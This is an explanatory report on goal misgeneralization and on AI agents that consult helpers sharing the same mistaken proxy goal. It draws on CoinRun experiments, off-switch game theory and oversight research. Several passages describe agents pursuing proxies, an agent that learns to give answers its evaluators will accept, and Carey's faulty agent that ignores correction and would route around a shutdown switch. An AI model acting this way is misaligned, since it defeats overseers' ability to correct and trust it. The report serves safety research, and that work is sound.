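# When an AI agent asks for help from a helper that shares its mistake about the goal

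## What does it mean for an agent and its helper to share a misunderstanding?

An AI agent is a system that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. It may steer a character through a game, search the web, book a flight, or write and run code. Its designers cannot foresee every situation it will meet, so they often let it hand a decision to a person or another AI system when it is unsure. Research papers use many names for this role, including mentor, expert, overseer, oracle, and supervisor. This report uses "helper" for all of them.

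A helper protects the agent only where the helper is right and the agent is wrong. If both have learned the same mistaken idea of the goal, the helper confirms the agent's mistake and the agent acts on it. A small video game shows how this can happen.

### The coin at the right-hand end

The game is CoinRun, which comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. There are obstacles in between, some of them moving, and touching one ends the level. Only the coin earns a reward. Agents learn the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward.

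Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, with 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. But as long as the coin was at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and the agents learned the easier one.

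Two experiments suggest that the agent isn't pursuing the coin, even weakly. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, ran a similar agent through 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that only moves or jumps to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, by bumping into it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward as before.

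### Spurious correlation, proxy, goal misgeneralization

One term for what went wrong is "spurious correlation", a statistical link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the data seen so far but not in general. In CoinRun the cue is the right-hand end of the level. Shah and colleagues recall an older example from image recognition, in which researchers deliberately showed a program wolves only in snowy pictures. The program then labeled any animal in snow a wolf and any other animal a husky.

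A proxy is a feature or goal that correlates with the intended goal (what the designers want) in training but can diverge from it later. Because of this correlation in the training data, a learner may mistake the proxy for the intended goal.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy in new situations, after training in which the proxy and the intended goal coincided. Armstrong and colleagues describe this with two rewards, R for the intended goal and R′ for the proxy. On the training levels, the agent behaves like one maximizing R′, which there is the same as behaving like one maximizing R. On the new levels, it still behaves like an agent maximizing R′ but no longer like one maximizing R.

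A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still acts competently. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck, so they do not count that failure. They extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning to learning systems of any kind. They also coined the name "goal misgeneralization"; an early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues used the term "objective robustness failure".

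Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions, neither of them rare. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new situations, and a proxy must fit the training data but later diverge from the intended goal. Whether the agent then settles on the proxy depends on which patterns its learning method picks up most easily, which is hard to predict. Langosco's team trained one agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents through different sequences of goals and found that they usually favored shape over color. The agents' choices between pairs of objects were also orderly, even though most of the pairs had not appeared in training.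 One score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. An agent with the wrong goal does not show the erratic behavior that an onlooker would notice.

In a related failure, the feedback itself is faulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a boat-racing agent that was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It circled through the same few targets and never finished the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between a badly specified goal and a badly learned one, and uses the moved coin as an example of a badly learned goal.

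Correct feedback therefore does not determine what an agent learns. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for agents that answer questions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. No training method that relies on feedback and looks only at behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that has learned to give whatever answer its human evaluators would accept scores just as well as an honest one. Asking the evaluators is a poor way to catch this, because the agent has learned to agree with them.

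This also happens outside toy games. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on factual questions, where a web search helps, and on math problems, where it does not. They added a meaningless tag, made to look like a web index entry, to the factual questions only. After training, the tag alone could trigger searches. On one set of school math problems, the agent searched in 0.9% of cases without the tag and 40.1% with it. Accuracy was 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so anyone grading only the final answers could easily have missed the change.

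### Four cases

For any single decision, the agent and the helper can each be right or wrong about what to do, which gives four cases. The table assumes that the agent follows the advice it gets.

| | Helper is right | Helper is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | The helper confirms a good move. Asking costs time and changes nothing. | The helper talks the agent out of a good move. Asking does harm. |
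| **Agent is wrong** | The helper corrects the agent. Asking pays. | The agent stays wrong. If both give the same wrong answer, the helper has also confirmed it. |

Asking for help is useful only when the agent is mistaken about the goal and the helper is not. Experiments on asking for help tend to start with this case. For example, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave a CoinRun agent a helper that had trained on levels with moved coins.

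Following a mistaken helper can do a lot of harm. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and had trained alongside a partner that knew the order. They then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could see that it was being penalized. In training, following the partner had always meant visiting the right spheres, so the agent had learned to follow the partner as a proxy for the goal.

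The lower right is the hardest to study, and part of the reason lies in how researchers measure reliance on advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, consider a person who decides with advice from an AI system. They define the person's reliance as the probability of taking the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

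γ = Pr(a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>)

Here a is the final choice, y<sup>AI</sup> is the AI's recommendation and y<sup>H</sup> is the person's own. The quantity is undefined when the two recommendations agree. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) exclude cases of agreement for a related reason. If the adviser and the decider say the same thing, nobody can tell whether the decider relied on the advice or would have made the same choice alone. Both exclusions are sensible for measuring reliance, but they drop every case in which the two parties agree on the same wrong answer.

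### "Go right"

Suppose the agent is in the middle of a level, with the coin on a ledge above it. Something about the scene makes it unsure, so it asks the helper what to do. Like the agent, the helper has only seen levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It sees that the way ahead is clear and answers "go right". The agent goes right and misses the coin. Anyone who reads the log will see that the agent was unsure and asked for help, and that the helper agreed with what it did.

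An agent and its helper have a shared proxy misunderstanding when both mistake the same proxy for the intended goal. Their shared blind spot is the set of levels on which this mistake misleads them both without either noticing. A false agreement occurs when both accept the same false claim about a particular level, such as "the way to win here is to go right."

The helper may be careful and skilled. Its advice is correct on every level of the kind it knows, and its record may look respectable even on the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues found that an agent that just heads right picks up the coin by accident more than half the time, so a supervisor who spot-checked a few outcomes could easily conclude that the advice works.

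Armstrong and colleagues also show how much a single answer can affect an agent. Their improved agent forms two guesses about what earns the reward and can show a person one picture for each, roughly "character at the coin" and "character at the right-hand end". The person picks one, and the agent trains further on that choice. With the correct answer, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels, against 59.13% for the ordinary agent. A helper who thought the goal was to go right would pick the other picture, and the agent would drop the correct guess, which it had at least kept open until then.

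A person probably wouldn't make this mistake in CoinRun, because people know from other games that coins are for collecting. The story is therefore more natural with a second AI system as the helper. But the person avoids the mistake by using knowledge from outside the training levels. In a task where nobody has such knowledge, a person who has seen only the agent's examples is no more able to identify the goal than a copy of the agent.

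### Other ways for a helper to be wrong

Suppose a helper knows that the goal is to get the coin but, when choosing between two answers, gives the wrong one at random one time in ten. Asking it three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 3 in 100. A helper that believes the goal is to go right gives the same answer all three times. Its error is systematic, meaning that it recurs in the same kind of case, so repeating the question does not reduce it.

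Another helper may recognize its own uncertainty and reply that it has never seen a coin up there and cannot say what it is for. This reply doesn't tell the agent what to do, but it warns the agent, which can then stop or ask elsewhere. A helper that shares the agent's proxy has no such doubt to report, because nothing on the screen conflicts with going right.

A helper's mistake may also differ from the agent's. If the helper thinks the aim is to reach the highest platform, it answers "go up". That answer is also mistaken, but it conflicts with the agent's plan, which is a sign that at least one of them has misunderstood the game.

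Different misunderstandings can still lead to the same behavior, though. Langosco and colleagues found two of them inside a single CoinRun agent. The part that chooses actions had learned to go right. The critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a situation, gave the highest value to standing at the wall that closes off the level. When the wall is solid, both lead the agent past a moved coin to the wall. The difference showed only when the researchers made the wall passable. The agent then walked through it in all 114 cases in which it got there, moving away from the spot that the critic valued most.

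People and machines can also make the same mistakes. In a study with 46 participants, von Felten and colleagues paired people who tended to neglect how rare dengue fever is with a diagnostic tool trained on data with too many dengue cases. The two biases had separate origins but reinforced each other. A shared blind spot can therefore come from a shared proxy or from two separate errors that happen to affect the same cases.

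### How a misunderstanding comes to be common to both

An agent and its helper can come to share a proxy in three main ways. They may have learned from the same data, like two players who have seen only levels with the coin at the right. One may have trained the other, so that a shortcut in a person's labels, or in another model's grades, passes into the agent that learns from them. Or both may have the same limited view of the situation. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent and its developers read the same weather reports, none of which records sunshine, so the developers cannot directly check what the agent tells them about sunshine.

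## How much protection does a fallible helper give?

A helper's value depends on how often each of the four cases occurs and how often the agent asks for help. These frequencies determine the failure rate, which is sensitive to how often the helper and the agent make the same mistake.

### The failure rate of an agent that sometimes asks

Let p be the share of decisions that the agent would get wrong on its own. It asks with probability q when it is wrong and s when it is right. The helper is wrong with probability r when the agent is wrong, and h when the agent is right. If the agent always takes the answer it gets, then

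failure rate = (1 − q)p + qpr + s(1 − p)h

The terms stand for mistakes the agent never asked about, mistakes the helper confirmed or failed to correct, and good moves the helper spoiled.

Suppose the agent and the helper each get 10% of decisions wrong, and the agent asks for help half the time when it is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. If their errors are independent, r and h are both 10%. Out of 1,000 decisions, the agent gets 100 wrong. It doesn't ask about 50 of these, so they stay wrong. It asks about the other 50, and the helper gets 5 of them wrong. The agent also asks about 45 of the 900 decisions it had right, and the helper gets 4.5 of those wrong on average. The total is 59.5 failures, or about 6.0%.

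A helper gives less protection when its errors overlap with the agent's. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far two judges err on the same items beyond what their separate error rates would produce by chance. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both judges err on exactly the same items. At a correlation of 0.3, the helper is wrong on 37% of the decisions that the agent gets wrong and 7% of the others, and the failure rate rises to 7.2%. At a correlation of 1, the helper confirms all of the agent's mistakes and overturns none of its correct decisions, so the failure rate is 10%, the same as if the agent had never asked.

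The helper's error rate is 10% throughout, so that rate alone does not determine how much protection the helper gives. If the helper erred only on decisions that the agent gets right, the failure rate would be 5.5%. A perfect helper would lower it only slightly further, to 5%, because the agent never asks about half of its mistakes.

Asking more often does not always help. If the agent asked about 90% of its mistakes instead of 50%, it would prevent another 36 failures per 1,000 decisions when the helper's errors are independent of its own. It would prevent about 25 at a correlation of 0.3, and none if the errors fully overlapped.

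The formula can overstate how much protection the helper gives, because it uses the same r for every mistake, whether or not the agent asks about it. An agent that asks mainly about cases that are hard for everyone will get worse answers than the helper's average record suggests. So r should be the helper's error rate on the mistaken decisions the agent asks about.

### Acting only when both agree

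A more cautious designer could have the agent consult the helper on every decision and act only if the two agree. Disagreement stops the agent. For yes-or-no questions, the only failures left are false agreements. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, the probability of a false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the chance that two independent judges are both wrong. The other term, which comes from the definition of correlation, is the extra probability that both are wrong when their errors are correlated. With more than two possible answers, the judges can be wrong in different ways, so the formula gives an upper limit on the chance that they make the same mistake.

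Some limits hold whatever the correlation. Known as the Fréchet bounds, they follow from the two error rates alone:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ probability that both are wrong ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

For two judges with 10% error rates, false agreements can therefore make up from 0% to 10% of decisions. The table compares the two ways of using the helper.

| Overlap of errors | Failures if the agent sometimes asks | False agreements if both must agree | Decisions on which the two disagree |
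|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance (ρ = 0) | 6.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Partial (ρ = 0.3) | 7.2% | 3.7% | 12.6% |
| Full (ρ = 1) | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Requiring agreement cuts failures from 10% to 1% if the errors are independent, but it is also the rule that loses the most protection when they are not. A designer who assumed independence when the true correlation was 0.3 would underestimate failures almost fourfold. The designer could not detect this from the last column, because the agent stops less often as the overlap grows and the system appears to run more smoothly.

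A more accurate helper limits the damage. If the agent errs on 10% of decisions and the helper on only 2%, false agreements cannot exceed 2%. If the agent shares all of the helper's errors, false agreements reach that 2% limit, ten times the 0.2% expected if the errors were independent. Yet the correlation between their errors is only about 0.43, because their error rates differ. A moderate correlation therefore doesn't rule out complete overlap.

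A small shared blind spot is enough to produce a correlation of 0.3 between two judges' errors. Suppose both judges are always wrong on the same 3.2% of decisions, such as levels with a moved coin, and err independently on 7% of the rest. Each judge is then wrong on 10% of all decisions, and the correlation is 0.3. If the agent moves to a setting where 30% of decisions are of the kind both judges always get wrong, false agreements rise from 3.7% to about 30%, although neither judge has changed. A correlation measured on one mix of cases may therefore be a poor guide to another.

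### Why an agent would defer at all

So far we have assumed that the agent asks for help. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to let a person overrule it. In the game, the agent wants whatever is best for the person, but it does not know U, the value to the person of an action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

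The incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the agent's best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U. A fully rational person allows good actions and stops bad ones, so waiting is never worse than acting. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be good or bad.

How much protection waiting gives depends on how well the person judges the action. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being good, with a value of 1, and a 10% chance of being bad, with a value of −5. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.9. If the judge has the independent 10% errors of the earlier example, waiting is worth 0.76, and at an error correlation of 0.3 it is worth 0.65. If the judge approves every action, good or bad, waiting is worth 0.4,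 the same as acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly assume that the person chooses based on U, the value of the action. If the choice is independent of U, as when lightning happens to cut the power, waiting can never beat the better of acting and switching off. A helper that shares the agent's proxy is more misleading than lightning because its choices do track value in ordinary cases, and fail to do so only in the cases where the agent needs them to.

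The game also covers the agent's incentives, which depend on what it believes. An agent that wrongly believes its helper is a perfect judge will expect 0.9 from waiting but get 0.4. It is willing to defer, but deferring gives it no protection.

#### Errors that do not shrink with the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study people who make mistakes. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their mathematical model of error is milder. The person is "noisily rational", allowing an action with probability

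π(U) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>)

where a larger β means more noise. With β = 1, such a person would approve an action of value −0.5 about 38% of the time, but one of value −5 less than 1% of the time. Mistakes become rare as the stakes rise. Nothing comparable holds for a shared proxy. A helper that judges actions by whether they lead to the right will approve a rightward move however much is lost by it.

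Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop this model of noise. They allow any belief about the action's value and any pattern of human error, and show that the best choice depends on only five numbers. These are the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's chances of judging correctly in each case. In the notation used above, with the agent inclined to act, waiting beats acting when

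(chance of bad) × (1 − r) × (average loss) > (chance of good) × h × (average gain)

This is the failure-rate calculation with stakes added. A large enough loss can justify asking even a poor helper, as long as it catches some bad actions. If r is 1, the left side is zero, and no loss is large enough to make asking worthwhile.

#### A helper with nothing to add

A perfectly rational helper can still be useless if it knows nothing that the agent doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to players who each see only part of the situation. A player's observations are called redundant if they add nothing about the situation once the other player's observations are known. If the helper's observations are redundant, there is a best joint strategy in which the agent never asks.

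Their main example involves deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the deletion code was written for. Each combination is equally likely. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly (−1), but new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5). Code that matches its system earns 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. An agent that never asked could earn 0.5 on average by running only old code. If it always asked, the pair could earn 1. The best strategy is to run old code at once and ask only about new code, which earns 1.75. Asking helps only because the person knows something about the computer that the agent doesn't. A helper that learned the goal from the same levels as the agent has no such extra information about the coin.

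### When the agent's own model is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider an agent that receives an order at every step and can either follow it or do what it infers the person really wants. They prove that following every order is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise the agent can do better by treating past orders as evidence about the person's preferences, since occasional slips get lost among many sensible orders. (Whether this would justify resisting a mistaken helper is a separate question.)

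This averaging removes random slips but not systematic errors. Repeated orders to go to the right-hand end of the level would only make the agent more confident that the person wants this. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not simply noisy versions of rational ones.

Milli and colleagues also test an agent whose model lacks some features the person cares about. This agent obeys too little and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. Irrelevant extra features do less harm, because they make the agent more obedient and it still outperforms one that obeys blindly. They therefore propose that the agent obey for a trial period (ten orders in their simulations) and count how often its model can account for a person's first order. If the model often fails, it is probably missing something, and the agent keeps obeying.

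The check is sensible when the person knows about the missing feature. But it relies on orders that surprise the agent, and a helper that also doesn't know about the feature would give none. The agent could then explain every order, pass the check, and conclude that its model was complete.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenges the off-switch result with the opposite case, in which the helper is right and the agent ignores it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an agent learns a person's goal while working towards it. Carey's agent can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign in the agent's reward function, so the −50 looks like +54 to the agent.

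In 5% of cases, the person's wishes make the risky path harmful and the sign is also wrong. The agent then takes that path whatever the person recommends. These cases alone lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the agent can gain elsewhere, since no path is worth more than 2. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it. A hard-wired shutdown command raises the average result to 0.9, but the benefit disappears if the agent can find a route that avoids the switch.

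Carey points out that the earlier theorems do not cover this agent because they assume that its beliefs about the reward are sound. An agent with a badly learned goal breaks the same assumption. Together, the two lines of criticism show that the agent must be open to correction on the point where it is mistaken, and the helper must be able to correct it there. In Carey's example, the agent is not open to correction. When the agent and the helper share a proxy, both conditions can fail.

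### Guarantees that use the helper as the yardstick

Other theoretical work examines whether an agent can learn safely when some mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent gets only one try, so it can't learn the right choice by trial and error and needs someone to ask.

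Their agent keeps a record of the situations in which it asked and what the helper did. Before taking an action, it checks whether the helper took that action in a recorded situation close enough to the current one. If so, the agent usually acts alone. Otherwise it asks and copies the answer. It also asks at random now and then to keep learning. The method assumes "local generalization", meaning that an action the helper chose in one situation works nearly as well in a similar situation as what the helper would choose there.

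Plaut and colleagues prove that the number of questions the agent asks and the agent's regret both grow more slowly than T, the number of steps. They define regret as the helper's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same place. As T grows, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks therefore both approach zero. This means that, over time, the agent does about as well as the helper and rarely asks for help.

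The approach can be very slow. Both quantities grow roughly like T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. When T is a million steps, ignoring constant factors, each is about 32,000 for one dimension and 530,000 for ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

For a shared misunderstanding, the definition of regret matters more than the speed. The agent's shortfall from the intended goal has two parts:

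(best possible − agent) = (best possible − helper) + (helper − agent)

The theorem limits only the gap between the helper's performance and the agent's. Suppose the helper believes the goal is to go right. On levels with moved coins, it might pick up the coin by accident about 55% of the time, like the crude rightward policy that Armstrong and colleagues tested. An agent that matches this performance has zero regret but misses almost half of the coins, so the theorem holds without giving any protection.

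Nothing in the procedure would reveal the problem. The agent never sees a reward, so it would behave the same way whether the reward was for coins or for reaching the wall. A coin on a ledge may well prompt a question, but once the agent has recorded the answer "go right", it has less reason to ask the next time, so it asks less often as it learns the mistake.

Plaut and colleagues present their choice of benchmark as an advantage because it lets them avoid assuming that the helper is optimal. That is fair, though they still have to assume something about the helper. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider only the chance of avoiding an irreparable error. They show that, in general, even having a helper that never causes a catastrophe is not enough. Unless the helper's behavior comes from a class of policies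 that is simple enough to learn, any agent must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the class is learnable, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the helper's. A helper that follows a simple proxy such as "always go right" is therefore a good teacher by this standard, because its policy is very easy to learn.

#### Pessimism and precedent

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) has more information because it observes its rewards. It keeps a set of theories about how the world works, large enough to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and picks the plan whose worst result under any of these theories is best. It hands the decision to the helper when the helper seems likely to earn clearly more, or when every plan of its own might earn nothing.

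In the long run, this agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as the helper, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better. In one example, heads gives twice the reward of tails, but the helper chooses between them by a fair coin toss, and the agent learns to favor heads. Doing better isn't guaranteed, though. Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it may never discover that the coin on the ledge is worth jumping for.

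Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody can define the event in advance. The helper may still cause it, so they say the result rules out a catastrophe only if "we trust the mentor not to cause this catastrophe". Once a mistaken helper has caused the event, the guarantee no longer applies to it.

They also distinguish a helper that takes over and acts from one that approves or rejects the agent's plans. Taking over can be safer because people may fail to recognize the steps towards a complicated disaster when a machine proposes them, even if they would never cause that disaster by accident themselves. This doesn't protect against a simple proxy for the goal, which misleads the helper's own actions as much as its approval.

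#### A weaker demand on the helper

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) measures regret against the best possible policy instead of the helper's policy. This seems to be the right comparison for a fallible helper, and it requires surprisingly little of the helper. The helper must never enter a trap, meaning a situation that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve. In every situation, it must also have at least a small probability, ε, of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. Where no action can lead to a trap, even a helper that acts at random would meet both conditions.

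A helper that always moves right fails the second condition because it never takes the jump that leads to the coin. If it occasionally jumped at random, it would meet the condition, and an agent like Kosoy's could learn to outperform it. The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both contain 1/ε, so they grow as ε shrinks.

The agent can benefit so much from a weak helper because Kosoy gives it the correct reward function from the start. It is uncertain only about the effects of its actions and the helper's habits. The theorem is therefore valuable for problems such as operating breakable machinery, but it offers little protection against a misunderstood goal. An agent that had learned the wrong reward function would use the same procedure to become very good at earning the wrong reward.

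### A helper that knows about the danger but not the goal

A helper doesn't necessarily have to understand the task. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) had an agent learn an efficient route to a destination in a small grid world. They then froze its policy and placed lava across the route in three places. The agent had never seen lava and would have walked straight through it.

A control layer on top of this policy chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the helper chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. If the agent asks and the helper oversees, the helper replaces the planned move with a random one that avoids the lava. The helper has no information about where the agent is going. Both receive the same reward, with a penalty of 50 for entering lava and small penalties for asking, overseeing and taking time.

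Overman and Bayati trained the control layer and the helper for 5,000 rounds. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500. The rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2% as both learned which areas were safe. In the route they show, the agent asks near the lava, takes a random safe step, and then finds its own way to the destination.

The helper is much worse than the agent at the task, but its r for lava in the failure-rate formula is very low. It doesn't know the destination, which causes a few detours. Overman and Bayati also bound the resulting loss. If each correction lowers expected value by at most ε compared with the agent's own plan, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to future rewards. The agent was trained with a γ of 0.99, so the total loss is at most 100ε.

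The same could hold in CoinRun. A helper that mistakes going right for the goal may still be excellent at spotting moving obstacles. An agent that asks it for help will then survive more often but miss the coin about as often as before. Protection is specific to the kind of error, so a good record on hazards is weak evidence that the helper understands the goal.

In the grid world, both players also get a correct signal from outside the pair, because the reward includes a penalty for lava. They learn from this penalty even though the agent has never seen lava before. If the designers had left lava off the list of dangers and the helper had not recognized it either, the agent would not have learned to ask. The helper could not have stopped the agent anyway, because in this game it can step in only when asked.

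Overman and Bayati then test the idea on 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent and the helper are two copies of the same 30-billion-parameter language model, each fine-tuned separately. The two models may well share a blind spot, but the test could not have revealed it, because its rules treat a risky step as safe whenever the agent asks and the helper oversees. The experiment therefore measures whether the pair learns when to consult, assuming that consulting works.

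## Does an agent with the wrong goal know when to ask?

The main failure-rate example assumed that the agent asks for help with half of its mistakes. An agent that has learned a proxy may ask for help with far fewer, because it asks when it is unsure, and it can pursue a proxy confidently.

A mistake can get past a helper if the agent never asks, or if it asks and gets a wrong answer. These cases are the terms (1 − q)p and qpr in the formula. A better rule for when to ask raises q but doesn't change r, the helper's error rate on the agent's mistakes. In the first case the log contains no question, and in the second it contains a question and a reply that supports what the agent did. Most experiments on asking for help can detect only the first kind of failure, because the researchers gave the agent a helper designed to always be right.

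### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues trained two CoinRun agents with the same algorithm. The first, which they call the weak agent, learned on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The second learned on levels where the coin had been moved, and served as the helper, standing in for a supervisor who knows the best move. They ran the weak agent on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It could ask for help at any step, and the helper's move replaced its own for that step only. Asking carried no penalty, but they recorded the share of steps on which the agent asked and compared methods at equal rates of asking.

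The first set of methods used the agent's own uncertainty. At each step, the agent computes a raw score for every possible move, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws a move. Trinh and colleagues tried five signals for asking:

- a low probability for the likeliest move
- a low raw score for the highest-scoring move
- a low probability for the move it drew
- a low raw score for the move it drew
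- high entropy, meaning that the probabilities are spread evenly over many moves

They set the thresholds using the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its top probability was lower than it had been on 80% of training steps.

The agent did better with any of the five methods than without help, even when it asked rarely, and no method was clearly better than the others. But a threshold that the agent would cross on 20% of training steps also made it ask on about 20% of steps in the new levels. The same was true of other thresholds. By these measures, the agent was about as confident when the coin had been moved as when it was in its usual place.

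The agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that at the wall the agent may notice that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending. A simpler explanation is that reaching the far right in training meant touching the coin and ending the level, so the agent had little experience of standing there. In either case, the agent asks after it has made the mistake. That may be tolerable in a game where the character can walk back, but not where the mistake is permanent.

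The second set of methods detected unusual scenes. Trinh and colleagues trained an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD on scenes from the training levels. It learns to map familiar scenes into a small region and scores a new scene by its distance from the center. One version used the raw picture, and the other used the agent's internal representation of it, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. The raw version barely beat the uncertainty methods, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. The internal version did better, but its requests for help showed no connection with the coin's appearance.

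Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. This clearly beat all five uncertainty methods and roughly matched the anomaly detector. They suspect that asking at random did well because some of the requests came early, while the helper could still steer the character to the coin.

### A coin that the agent does not represent

To get an idea of what better timing could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels themselves. At each step, each policy decided only whether the weak agent or the helper should move. This isn't a usable method, since designers don't normally have the test levels in advance. Both policies far outperformed every other method, and even the helper acting alone.

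The two policies reached this result in different ways. The policy that saw the raw picture called the helper on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the weak agent's internal representation called the helper on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second policy tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

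Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. They inferred this from how the second policy behaved and did not directly examine the network for a trace of the coin. But the conclusion fits the rest of the evidence. During training, the agent could earn full reward by heading right, so it had no need to distinguish the coin from the scenery. If its internal state does not represent the coin, no rule that relies on that state can single out the misplaced coin, whatever the threshold.

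### The same experiment with a helper that shares the proxy

The helper in this experiment had learned the true goal from the test levels. Suppose instead that the helper is a second agent trained, like the first, on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.

In the extreme case, the helper is an exact copy of the agent, so it draws its move from the same probabilities the agent would have used. If the decision to ask depends only on the scene, asking doesn't change the probability of any move, and the pair would collect the same number of coins on average whether the agent asked 90% of the time or never. This holds for random asking, the anomaly detector, three of the five uncertainty signals, and even the policies trained on the test levels. With the other two signals, the agent asks when it happens to draw an unlikely move. The copy then draws again and usually gets a more likely one,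 so asking would strengthen the agent's habit of heading right.

A second agent trained separately would differ from the first in its details. If the first agent never asked for help, the result would be its own, and if it asked at every step, the result would be the second agent's. If both resemble the agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested, each would pick up the coin in about 59% of levels. Asking at only some steps might do slightly better if one agent were better at clearing gaps and the other at dodging enemies, but neither would steer towards a coin.

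The timing of questions would hardly matter either, because an early question gets the same kind of answer as a late one. Even if the agent detected every misplaced coin and asked each time, the helper would tell it to keep going. Asking more often prevents no failures, as with the fully overlapping errors discussed earlier.

Trinh and colleagues did not try this swap, and non-exhaustive searches of the literature found no other experiment that did. The prediction therefore rests on reasoning about a known setup. Testing it would require only a second training run of the weak agent.

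### A map of the agent's blind spots

If an agent's uncertainty is misleading, a helper might teach it when not to trust itself. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driving agent that trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, it can't tell an ambulance from a large white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the two situations look identical to the agent but require different actions.

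A blind spot is an observation for which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that could produce that observation. The helper sees the real situation and either corrects the agent while the agent acts or demonstrates the task while the agent compares the helper's actions with its own.

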